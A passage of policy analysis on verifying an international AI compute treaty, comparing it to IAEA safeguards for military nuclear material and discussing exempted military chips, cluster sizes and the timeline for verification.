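The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors, but the state has to keep the agency informed of the total quantity. A compute treaty could likewise exempt a declared number of military chips from inspection but still count them. The number would have to be low, because a military cluster of 50,000 H100s could complete the large agent run in 90 days, and 250 chips could complete the small one.

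Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An army could do this by keeping on its bases only the chips it needs for weapons and command systems, and putting large clusters where inspectors can visit. They judge that verifying compliance with rules on data-centre computation could become possible after about five years of serious effort, but that verification would remain limited for rules on AI-enabled weapons.
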